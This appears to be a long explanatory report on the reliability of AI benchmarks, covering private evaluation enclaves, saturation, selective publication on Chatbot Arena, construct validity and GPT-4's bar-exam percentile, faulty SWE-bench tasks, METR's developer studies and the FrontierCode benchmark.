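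OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the answers. OpenMined is the nonprofit that makes PySyft, the software that coordinated the exchange. It had rehearsed with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute in 2024, using only the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset.

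The pilot did not achieve everything in the design. Some of the code that runs Gemini is proprietary, and rewriting it to use only open functions would have taken too much work. AVERI therefore accepted that it could not inspect all of the code or confine it to the approved list. Outsiders also can't rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because each build uses private signing keys.

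Google's multiple roles in the pilot are a more basic weakness. The guarantee assumes that the company running the computers will not collude with the chip manufacturer against the people using them. In the pilot, Google ran the computers, owned the model, and provided the services that signed and verified the report on the enclave's software. The enclave still protected the prompts much better than an ordinary endpoint would, since Google could not simply have read them in a log. But evaluators, including those who distrust Google, have to trust it more than the design intends.

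The procedure also doesn't show that the weights in the enclave were the ones Google's customers use. Trask and colleagues give no scores, so readers can't compare the results with those from the public endpoint. The largest models need many machines at once, a setup the researchers name as their next step. They put the computing overhead at under 5% and say that legal agreements and code review take most of the effort.

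### Why private tests still wear out

A benchmark can lose its value even if nobody leaks a question. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close together that it can't tell them apart, near the highest score any model has reached. They measure this by comparing the best score with the fifth best:

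R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

saturation index = exp(−R²)

The index falls from near 1 to near 0 as the gap grows relative to the error. Akhtar and colleagues calculated it for 60 benchmarks and found that 29 scored at least 0.7, which they count as high saturation.

That total depends on an unusual standard error formula, in which the researchers replaced the number of questions with its square root to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. On a 500-question test where the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 85%, this formula gives an index of 0.77, which counts as highly saturated. The ordinary formula gives 0.003, which is very low. When the researchers tried the ordinary formula on their own data, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order changed little.

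Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and they conclude that creators should not rely on secrecy alone. But they compared 56 public benchmarks with only 4 private ones. If about half of all benchmarks are saturated, four picked at random will all be unsaturated about 7% of the time. So even if none of the private benchmarks had been saturated, the evidence that secrecy helps would have been weak. The study found no sign of a large benefit from secrecy, but it could easily have missed one.

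Keeping a test private makes it less likely that a high score comes from memory, but the test will probably still saturate. Even if nobody leaks it, it becomes too easy once models improve enough to do the work. A public design also lets developers train on similar problems, because they know what kind of question to expect.

Akhtar and colleagues found that benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of similar age. Larger benchmarks also held up better, but this is partly because the index depends on standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows.

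### Publishing only the best score

A developer can also make a model look better than it is by choosing which results to publish. Suppose it has several versions of a model, each of which would get 70% of a very large pool of questions right, and tests each version on a different random set of 200. The standard error is 3.2 points, so some versions will score above 70% by luck. On average, the highest score will be

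expected best score = true accuracy + c × standard error

where c depends on the number of versions:

| Versions tested | c | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 71.8% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 75.0% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 76.5% |
| 50 | 2.25 | 77.3% |

Even if each score is honestly measured, a developer that tests ten versions of a model and publishes only the best score overstates the model's ability by 5 points. The effect is smaller if all the versions answer the same 200 questions, because some of their chance errors are shared. An outsider who reruns the winning version on those questions will reproduce part of the error, because that version won partly by happening to do well on them. Testing it on new questions removes the error.

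Singh and colleagues found that companies could select which results to publish on Chatbot Arena. Between January and March 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4, they identified 27 unreleased versions of Meta's models and 10 of Google's on the main leaderboard. The site gave each company its results privately and published a score only for the version the company released. The researchers disclose that many of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

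How much a company gains depends on how noisy the ratings are. Arena calculates them from the votes with a formula like the one for chess ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 11 points about 52%. To measure the noise, Singh and colleagues secretly submitted the same Cohere model twice. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the two margins of error overlap, and the gap is indeed only about 1.1 standard errors. But picking the better copy is worthwhile because chance alone can put four other models between two copies of the same one.

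The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. That gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so at least part of it was probably a real difference in what voters liked. Arena considers this kind of selection useful because it helps companies find their best models. This argument is strong if voters' preferences match what other users want, but otherwise the company has just found the version that Arena's voters like best.

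The two groups disagree most about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues ran a simulation and report in one part of their paper that testing ten versions adds about 100 points, and in another that testing twenty adds about 50. Both figures can't be right for the same spread of abilities, since testing more versions should produce a larger gain. Arena points out that the researchers chose the spread themselves, so the simulation can't show how much anyone gained on the site. Arena estimates that 50 tests with 3,000 votes each would add about 11 points, and that the advantage would fade as new votes came in.

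Luck alone could plausibly produce Arena's figure. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 identical versions would score about 14 points too high on average. If the versions really differ, picking the best could raise the score more, and new votes would not remove the part of the gain that comes from real differences.

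Singh and colleagues also accused Arena of favouring a few large companies through an unstated policy, and found no private tests by academic laboratories. Arena answered that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. It also promised to state explicitly that every developer could test several versions, which suggests the earlier policy had not made this clear.

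Arena's first reply stressed that the site publishes a score only for the model a company releases. The reply disappointed the programmer Simon Willison, who thought it missed the main problem. A company could still test dozens of versions, release the one with the highest score and leave the others unreported, so the site was encouraging companies to game it.

LMArena (the site's name at the time) changed its policy in May 2025. If a developer tests more than ten versions at once, the released model's score is now provisional until it has 2,000 new votes. If those votes are added to 3,000 old ones, an 11-point advantage falls to about 7 points. The score is not marked provisional if the developer tests ten versions, although the best of ten identical versions would still score about 10 points too high. Singh and colleagues had asked for a limit, such as three versions at a time, and for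 permanent publication of every score, but the policy includes neither.

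## Whether the questions measure what they claim to measure

Even if a tester keeps the questions secret, runs the test often enough and publishes every result, the score shows only how well the model answers questions of that kind. Claiming that it measures legal reasoning or programming ability requires separate evidence. Psychologists have worked on this problem for much longer than computer scientists, because nobody can observe intelligence or anxiety directly. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure.

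### The idea in psychology

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, explained construct validity, a term they had recently introduced with other members of an American Psychological Association committee. The committee distinguished four kinds of validity. A test has predictive validity if its scores forecast a later result the tester cares about, and concurrent validity if they match another measure taken around the same time. It has content validity if its questions are a fair sample of some defined set. Construct validity matters when the tester wants to measure a quality behind the answers and has no such result or set to check against. They call this quality a construct, "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance".

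In their example, students' scores on a test have a correlation of 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they hear that they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 no relation.) That is enough if the tester only wants to predict sweating. But if the tester claims that the test measures proneness to anxiety, academic ambition is a rival explanation, because ambitious students might also sweat at such news. The scores also correlate with other students' ratings of how tense the person is (0.45) and with an established anxiety scale (0.68), but hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety, unlike ambition, explains this pattern. Agreement with other measures of anxiety is called convergent evidence, and lack of agreement with measures of other things is called discriminant evidence.

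Samuel Messick argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) that validity is a property of how people interpret a score, not of the test itself. A history exam with difficult wording may measure knowledge of history in fluent readers but mostly reading ability in people still learning the language. On this view, evidence that a test is valid for people does not show that it is valid for language models.

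Messick asked for several kinds of evidence:

- The tasks should cover all the important parts of the ability.
- People should actually use the ability to solve them.
- The scoring should reflect how the parts of the ability fit together.
- The results should hold for other tasks, groups and settings.
- The scores should relate to other measures as the theory predicts.
- Any harm from using the test should not come from faults in it.

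Messick thought the most illuminating evidence might come from directly studying how people reach their answers, for instance by having them think aloud. For a closed model, the nearest equivalent is the unedited reasoning text, which the developer keeps private.

A test can fail to measure an ability because it leaves out important parts of that ability or because something irrelevant affects the score. For example, difficult wording can make a history exam too hard, and a comprehension test can be too easy for a reader who already knows the passage. Contamination makes a test too easy in the same way, because the model has already seen the questions in training.

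### GPT-4's percentile on the bar exam

GPT-4's bar exam result shows how much interpretation can go into one number. Half the marks are for 200 multiple-choice questions, and the other half are for six essays and two practical tasks. GPT-4 scored 158 out of 200 on the multiple-choice half and 140 out of 200 on the written half, for a total of 298 out of 400, which OpenAI placed around the 90th percentile. GPT-3.5 scored 213, around the 10th percentile.

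Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find the source of the 90th percentile that OpenAI reported for GPT-4. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and none of the sources in OpenAI's report covers the exam. The law professor Daniel Martin Katz and three co-authors, who had run the exam for OpenAI, mentioned a percentile chart "from a recent exam administration" in a footnote to an early draft of their paper. Illinois used to publish such charts for a similar exam, and its February 2019 chart puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile.

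Most people who take the exam in February are retaking it after failing in July. In February 2021, for instance, Illinois had 426 repeat candidates and 284 new ones. Martínez therefore compared GPT-4 with other groups:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written work |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
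| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

The last row follows from the one above it. Martínez assumed that first-time candidates' scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 287.6, and inferred the spread from New York's pass rate. On that curve, 62% of candidates score below 298 and 31% score below 270, the most common pass mark. GPT-4's percentile among the 69% who pass is then

(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) = 45%

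The paper's abstract gives 48% for this figure, but its tables and main text give 45%.

These are estimates, since nobody outside the exam organisation has the full distribution of scores. Katz and the other original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress's *Stellar or so-so?*. Still, a group made up mostly of people who have just failed is a poor stand-in for test takers in general, and the estimates for all the other groups are more than 20 percentiles lower. The relevant estimate depends on the comparison, and for GPT-4 against qualified lawyers it is the 45th percentile.

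The score for the multiple-choice half is better supported. Martínez ran those questions 50 times and GPT-4 got 75.6% right, compared with 75.7% in the original work. But the score varied with the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% right with a bare instruction to answer the question and 79.5% with worked examples, which moved it from the 64th to the 87th percentile of first-time candidates.

GPT-4's score on the written half is less certain. Chicago-Kent's *Just the Beginning* reports that Katz and the co-authors graded it themselves. Official graders receive training and detailed guidelines, and practise on 30 shared essays until their marks agree. Katz's team compared GPT-4's work with Maryland's "representative good answers", whose marks are unknown, and gave some blinded samples to independent lawyers as a check. If an official grader had given the written half ten points fewer, GPT-4's total would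 have been 288, almost exactly the average for first-time candidates.

### An exam designed for people

Even a correct percentile wouldn't show what the exam measures in a model. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss the linguist Emily Bender's objection that tests designed for people lack construct validity when applied to bots. Examiners can't watch every candidate practise law, so they test a small part of the work and infer the rest. The inference is reasonable to the extent that the tested and untested abilities go together in people. Someone who has learned enough law to pass has probably also learned to read a contract closely and to notice when a familiar rule doesn't fit.

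A language model has read so many similar exam questions that, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, it can get by with much shallower reasoning than a person would need. They add that the bar exam gives too much weight to subject knowledge, which models are best at, and too little to practical skills. Martínez points out that the exam doesn't cover the law of any particular state, and that a closed-book exam is effectively open-book for a model with a huge training set.

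This objection doesn't depend on contamination. OpenAI found none of the bar exam questions in GPT-4's training data, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves thought the exam was probably new. A model can still answer a new question by a method that would be of little use with a client.

GPT-4's other results give the objection some support. On the GRE, an exam for entry to graduate school, GPT-4 scored around the 99th percentile for verbal ability and the 54th for writing. On the bar exam it did far better on multiple choice than on written work, whereas Martínez expects people's scores on the two halves to be highly correlated. A total score describes a candidate less well when their results are this uneven. But people's results can be uneven too, and part of the gap on the bar exam may come from how Katz's team graded the written work.

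OpenAI did not say that GPT-4 could practise law. In its report, it described "human-level performance on various professional and academic benchmarks" and, in the same sentence, called the model less capable than people in many real-world situations. The objection also does not show that GPT-4 was bad at legal work. Current models are much stronger, and some may well have the abilities the exam was meant to detect, but a bar exam score would be weak evidence of that for the same reasons as in 2023.

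### Using the scores to rank models

A test that is poor at comparing a model with a lawyer may still be good at comparing two models. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 85 points on the bar exam, and the gap is large whichever group of test-takers Martínez compares them with. Among first-time candidates, for example, GPT-3.5 is at the 2nd percentile and GPT-4 is at the 62nd.

Different benchmarks also tend to rank models similarly. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73, which measures how closely two benchmarks match in the order they give the same models. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, this means that two benchmarks put a random pair of models in the same order about 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

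This agreement is the reason for the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, resembles item response theory, a technique from educational testing for comparing students who took different exams. In the standard formula of this kind,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

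where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Models that took several benchmarks link them together. If the same models score around 80% on one benchmark and 40% on another, the other is harder, and a new model that took only the harder one can still get a place on the common scale.

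Benchmarks tend to rank models alike, so one number can summarise much of what they show. This agreement also makes it harder to claim that one benchmark measures reasoning and another knowledge. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and applied two checks from psychology: benchmarks meant to measure the same thing should rank models alike, and they should do so more than benchmarks meant to measure different things. They compared 48 of the benchmarks, after dropping four on which the models hardly differed and four with formatting problems.

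Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as much as with one another. To check this on individual questions, the researchers hid a fifth of the answers and predicted which were correct, first using a single ability level per model for a pair of benchmarks, then using a separate level for each benchmark. They scored the predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate levels improved this score by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, compared with 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks.

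Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Those meant to measure the same quality, such as bias, often ranked models quite differently. Desai and colleagues don't conclude that the tests are badly made, because "bias" may cover several separate things. They did find that the tests clearly distinguish one pair of qualities, refusing harmful requests and avoiding needless refusals. Models that are good at the first tend to be worse at the second, and using separate ability levels for the two improved the predictions for these tests by 0.062.

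Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared format predicted agreement between benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Benchmarks graded by a model resembled one another especially closely.

BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, includes the question "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that is simply bad at reasoning. Desai and colleagues found that models' accuracy on BBQ correlates more strongly with their reasoning scores than with their scores on other bias tests. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report with a new model, so a company that improves a model's reasoning could appear to have made it less biased.

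None of this proves that reasoning and knowledge are the same ability in a model. Scores on both could rise together because larger models are usually better at most things, just as children with bigger shoes tend to know more words because they are older. The open models in the study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion weights. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability, which might be hiding separate skills. Agreement across such a wide range of models is therefore only weak evidence about two leading models of similar strength. One could be better at law and the other at programming, and a combined index would give them similar scores.

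### A review of 445 benchmarks

Problems like these are less likely when a benchmark's creators say exactly what they want to measure and choose questions to match. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often creators do this. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, most from 2018 to 2024, and searched titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189. GPT-4o mini cut these to 522, after the researchers had compared its choices with human ones on a sample of 50. Then 29 experts read the remaining articles and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

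The experts answered 21 questions about each article, covering what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the conclusions its creators drew. The main results were:

| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks with no definition of what they measure | 21.8% |
| Definitions that are contested, among those given | 47.8% |
| Benchmarks that use only convenience samples | 12.3% |
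| Benchmarks that use convenience samples in part | 27.0% |
| Benchmarks with error estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Benchmarks whose creators present evidence of validity | 53.4% |

Only about 41% of the benchmarks (the first two rows combined) had a definition that most researchers would accept. A convenience sample is one that a benchmark's creators chose because it was easy to get, such as an existing exam. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's AIME score is weak evidence of how it would handle larger numbers. Less than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

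The percentages depend on the experts' judgement. Two experts independently coded 46 of the articles, and their agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. Experts can disagree about whether a definition is contested, but they can more easily tell whether an article uses a statistical test. The review also covered only conference papers, so it left out tests that companies publish themselves, including SWE-bench Verified.

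Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Test creators should define what they want to measure, test for that alone, and choose tasks that represent it fairly. Testing for it alone includes measuring separately how well a model follows the required answer format, so that formatting errors don't count as failures of reasoning. If creators reuse old questions, they should explain the drawbacks. They should also check for contamination and hold some questions back, report statistical uncertainty, study the mistakes that models make, and argue explicitly that the test is valid.

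They apply this list to GSM-8K as an example. They consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics, with clear aims and purpose-written questions, although contamination has probably raised scores over time. They find less support for interpreting the same scores as a measure of logical reasoning, because the test's difficulty also comes from reading comprehension, which its creators did not measure separately.

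### Faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified

Careful definitions don't help if individual questions are broken. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to exclude broken questions. Three engineers checked each of 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, and OpenAI kept 500. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of those, which its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

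The auditors found serious faults in 82 of the tasks they examined, or 59.4%. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details of the original fix that a correct solution didn't need. In 18.8%, they checked for behaviour that the task description never mentioned. A further 5.1% had various other problems.

One faulty task comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code and includes a tool that diagrams a program's structure. A user had complained that the tool ignored type hints, which are notes about what kind of value a variable holds. The programmer who fixed this added a function called "get_annotation", which the tests load by name but the task description doesn't mention. A model could fix the problem correctly using a function with a different name, and the tests would stop with an error before checking whether the diagram was right.

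In another task, from the algebra library SymPy, the original change fixed three problems with one function. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often made the requested fix correctly and then failed the tests for the other two problems.

In Messick's terms, both tasks are hard for irrelevant reasons, since even a good programmer can't know what name a stranger chose for a function. A model that remembers the original fix from its training data knows the name, so the same fault makes the task easier for it. Strict tests therefore increase the effect of contamination. OpenAI reported evidence that models that had seen a problem in training were more likely to solve it, because they had the extra information the tests required.

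The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be 83.6%. The best score was already 80.9% when OpenAI published the audit, which left little room to show further progress. But some of the 82 were probably only very difficult, so 83.6% is not an exact limit.

The 59.4% can't be applied to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that o3 often failed. Most of the tasks with lenient tests would therefore be among the 362 that it left out. The audit is good evidence that some failures were undeserved, but we can't tell from it how many passes were undeserved.

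### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In February OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks are longer and more realistic, and 731 of them are public. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and published the results in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter first flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Five engineers also reviewed every flagged task separately.

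The agents and the researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and the engineers counted 249. Some tests were too strict or covered too little of the requested feature, and some prompts left out requirements or pointed models towards the wrong behaviour. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

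An outsider can use these figures to calculate the minimum number of broken tasks that the top-scoring model passed. Its score of 80.3% means it passed 587 of the 731 tasks. If 200 tasks are broken, the model must have passed at least 56 of them, even if it solved all 531 sound ones.

| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 (27.4%) | 249 (34.1%) |
| Sound tasks | 531 (72.6%) | 482 (65.9%) |
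| Fewest broken tasks the model passed | 56 (7.7 points) | 105 (14.4 points) |
| Possible score on the sound tasks alone | 73% to 100% | 70% to 100% |

Broken tasks probably contributed more than 7.7 or 14.4 points to the model's score, since those figures are correct only if it solved every sound task. If it solved 90% of the sound tasks, about 15 to 21 points would come from broken ones.

A model can pass a broken task in several ways. Its fix may be incomplete but still pass because the tests cover too little. It may guess a requirement missing from the prompt, or infer it from conventions in the nearby code, which is a real programming skill. It may also remember the original fix. Or the auditors may have been wrong to call the task broken, since their two reviews disagreed on some details.

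Incomplete fixes probably can't account for all the points. OpenAI reports that low-coverage tests were the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks according to the agents, and 9.4% according to the engineers. Even if the model passed all of those tasks, about 4 or 5 points would remain unexplained. That estimate is rough because the engineers often found more than one fault in a task, so some tasks listed under another fault may also have had lenient tests.

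The score records only whether the model passed each task, so it can't show whether a pass came from a correct fix, an incomplete fix that the tests missed, a lucky guess or memory. Someone with the code the model wrote could write extra tests to find incomplete fixes. Repeating the task would expose lucky guesses, which should fail on some attempts. Memory is harder to identify, because a model that remembers a function's name and one that works it out from neighbouring code may both write the same name every time.

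### Public tests and published audits

The tasks and tests in SWE-bench Verified were public from the start. Anyone who opened the pylint tests could have seen that they loaded a function the description didn't mention, and anyone who doubts OpenAI's account can still check them. Readers can't do the same for FrontierMath, whose problems are mostly private.

Companies used SWE-bench Verified as a leading measure of programming ability for 18 months, from August 2024 until OpenAI's audit. Its faults probably lasted that long partly because checking was expensive. In the audit, six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks, which amounts to at least 828 reviews, and few outsiders could pay for that. Faults are also hard to spot while models are weak, because a failed task then looks like a failure of the model. Anyone could check the benchmark because it was open, but openness did not provide the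 money or a reason to do it thoroughly, and OpenAI, which finally did, competes on the same leaderboards. Checking is getting cheaper now that AI agents can do much of the work, and OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro after only five months.

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that researchers had warned about such problems for years, with too little effect on how people used the scores. Ganhotra describes an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. The director cannot know that the model may have passed some tasks from memory, or that the tests include requirements missing from the task descriptions.

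Ganhotra's remedy is the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Whoever publishes a score should also publish how people reviewed the tasks, which ones they removed, what unstated details the tests require, what precautions they took against leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, they should give a separate score for that part.

OpenAI's audits fall short of this standard. Ganhotra notes that the company published its findings without labels showing which tasks it had judged broken. For SWE-bench Pro, this means an outsider can tell only that the leading model solved between 70% and 100% of the sound tasks. With the labels and the model's results on each task, anyone could calculate the exact figure and challenge labels that looked wrong.

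One drawback of publishing everything is that a list of the function names the tests require would help any model that later trained on it. This matters little for a benchmark that people have stopped using. If a benchmark is still in use, its creators could put the required names into the task descriptions, which would remove the fault for every model at once.

Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks, where outsiders can check even less. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported 73.1% on a benchmark called "Expert-SWE (Internal)" and disclosed nothing about what the benchmark contained or how anyone had vetted it. A company could keep its tasks private and still say how many of them reviewers examined and how many they rejected. Readers would at least know whether the company had reviewed the tasks, though they would have to trust its account.

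## How well test scores predict results at work

An engineering director who reorganises a team because a model scored 70% on SWE-bench Verified is assuming that the score has predictive validity, in this case that it predicts how much working software the team will produce. Even if the test has good questions and a correct answer key, someone still has to check this assumption by measuring the same models on the test and on the outcome, then comparing the two.

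A test may rank models correctly and still give a badly wrong idea of how much work they can do. A buyer choosing between two models needs only the ranking, while an employer deciding whether to hand over a job also needs to know how often the model will do it properly.

Few studies measure both test scores and results at work, and those that do usually cover only a few models. A test unrelated to results at work would still put five models in the right order by chance once in 120 tries. Newer models also tend to be better at most things, so almost any test will rank a 2026 model above a 2024 one, whether or not it measures anything an employer needs.

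### Developers with and without AI

Most of the evidence is about programming, and much of it comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Its first trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), measured results at work directly. In early 2025, 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects that they had worked on for five years on average. AI use was randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. When it was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

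Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though the sample was small and the 95% interval runs from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Their impression was wrong by nearly 40 percentage points, which is a reason to measure the effect instead of relying on users' opinions.

The trial measured how long skilled developers take with a model's help, including any time spent writing prompts, waiting and correcting the result. Coding benchmarks measure what a model can finish alone, so the trial doesn't show that the benchmarks were inaccurate. These developers also knew their projects very well, so they had less to gain from the help than a newcomer would.

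The slowdown probably no longer holds. METR (2026) reported in February on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial were now 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new developers were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks the true gains were probably larger than these estimates.

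The problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join the trial, which paid $50 an hour instead of the earlier $150. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Suppose AI saves 10% of the time on half of a developer's tasks and 60% on the other half, and all the tasks would take equally long by hand. The true saving is 35%. If the developer holds back half of the tasks where AI helps most, the measured saving will be only 27%.

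Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent ran, so they had trouble saying how long a task had taken. METR called the new data an unreliable signal and began redesigning the study. As the tools improve, it becomes harder to find people willing to work without them for a comparison.

### Patches that pass the tests

METR's next study, published in March 2026, compared models' scores on SWE-bench Verified with maintainers' reviews of the same models' work on the same tasks (METR, 2026). The benchmark accepts any change to the code (a patch) that passes the tests, but in real projects a maintainer also has to agree to merge it. METR therefore paid four maintainers of three projects in the benchmark (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) to review 296 AI-written patches as if deciding whether to merge them.

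The patches covered 95 tasks and came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, and METR did not tell them who had written each one.

Across the five models, about 56% of attempts passed the tests, but the maintainers would have merged only about 21%. Part of this gap exists because the maintainers were strict or inconsistent. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, even though all of them had been good enough for the real project. METR adjusted for this by dividing the merge rates by 0.68, which raises 21% to about 31%. The remaining gap is 24 points, based on METR's unrounded figures.

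The 68% figure comes from 47 patches and has a margin of error of about ±13 points, which METR's intervals don't include. Even if the true figure were 55%, the gap would still be about 18 points, so the main finding doesn't depend on the exact figure.

The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the bug. The mix of reasons differed by model, but the test scores didn't reflect this. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on 60 of the 95 tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 51, yet the maintainers would have merged hardly any more of Claude 4 Opus's patches. Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed on only three more tasks than Claude 4 Opus, but its code was better. The larger improvement therefore came with Claude 4.5 Sonnet, even though the score rose more with Claude 4 Opus.

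METR assumed that a maintainer would reject every patch that failed the tests. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit, which found that at least 16% of the benchmark's tasks were faulty, mostly because their tests rejected correct solutions. METR had checked its assumption on a small sample and found wrongly rejected patches on 1 of 27 tasks. With so few tasks, the true rate could be from about 1% to 18%. If good patches failed the tests more often than METR assumed, the models' work was somewhat better than the merge rates suggest.

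The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because each had a single attempt and no chance to respond to the maintainer's comments, as a human contributor normally would. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems and does not claim that the models were incapable of mergeable work. However, the maintainers did not penalize the models for leaving out new tests, which they would normally expect with a patch.

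METR also found that the merge rate was rising about 10 points a year more slowly than the test score, but this result disappears when the analysis includes only the best models of their time. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, and current models are far stronger. The 24-point gap therefore applies to older models, and no equivalent figure exists for the models of late 2026.

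### Grading for what a maintainer would accept

Another response is to build the maintainer's standards into the test. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) presents a benchmark of this kind from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects' code, along with criteria for a patch they would merge. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the grading combines hidden tests with a list of criteria covering correct behaviour, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions.

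Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and stricter criteria, and its prompts deliberately omit more. For example, a prompt may describe a bug in one part of the code when the same bug exists in a related part, and a thorough programmer would find and fix both. Most coding benchmarks don't test this because their prompts spell out what the model has to do. The original programmers often didn't meet the new criteria, and in 80% of the tasks Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged.

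The stricter version separates the models much more clearly:

| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

SWE-2 trailed the leader by less than 5 points on version 1.1 and by more than 21 on version 2.0. A customer who chose it for the small gap on the older test would have found it further behind than expected on work like that in the newer one.

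In November Anthropic reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest in its comparison. A patch scores zero if it fails any essential criterion, and otherwise gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets. A model could reach 49% by writing perfect patches for 49% of the tasks, or by meeting the essential criteria on 60% of them and averaging 82% on those. The score therefore doesn't mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the model's patches.

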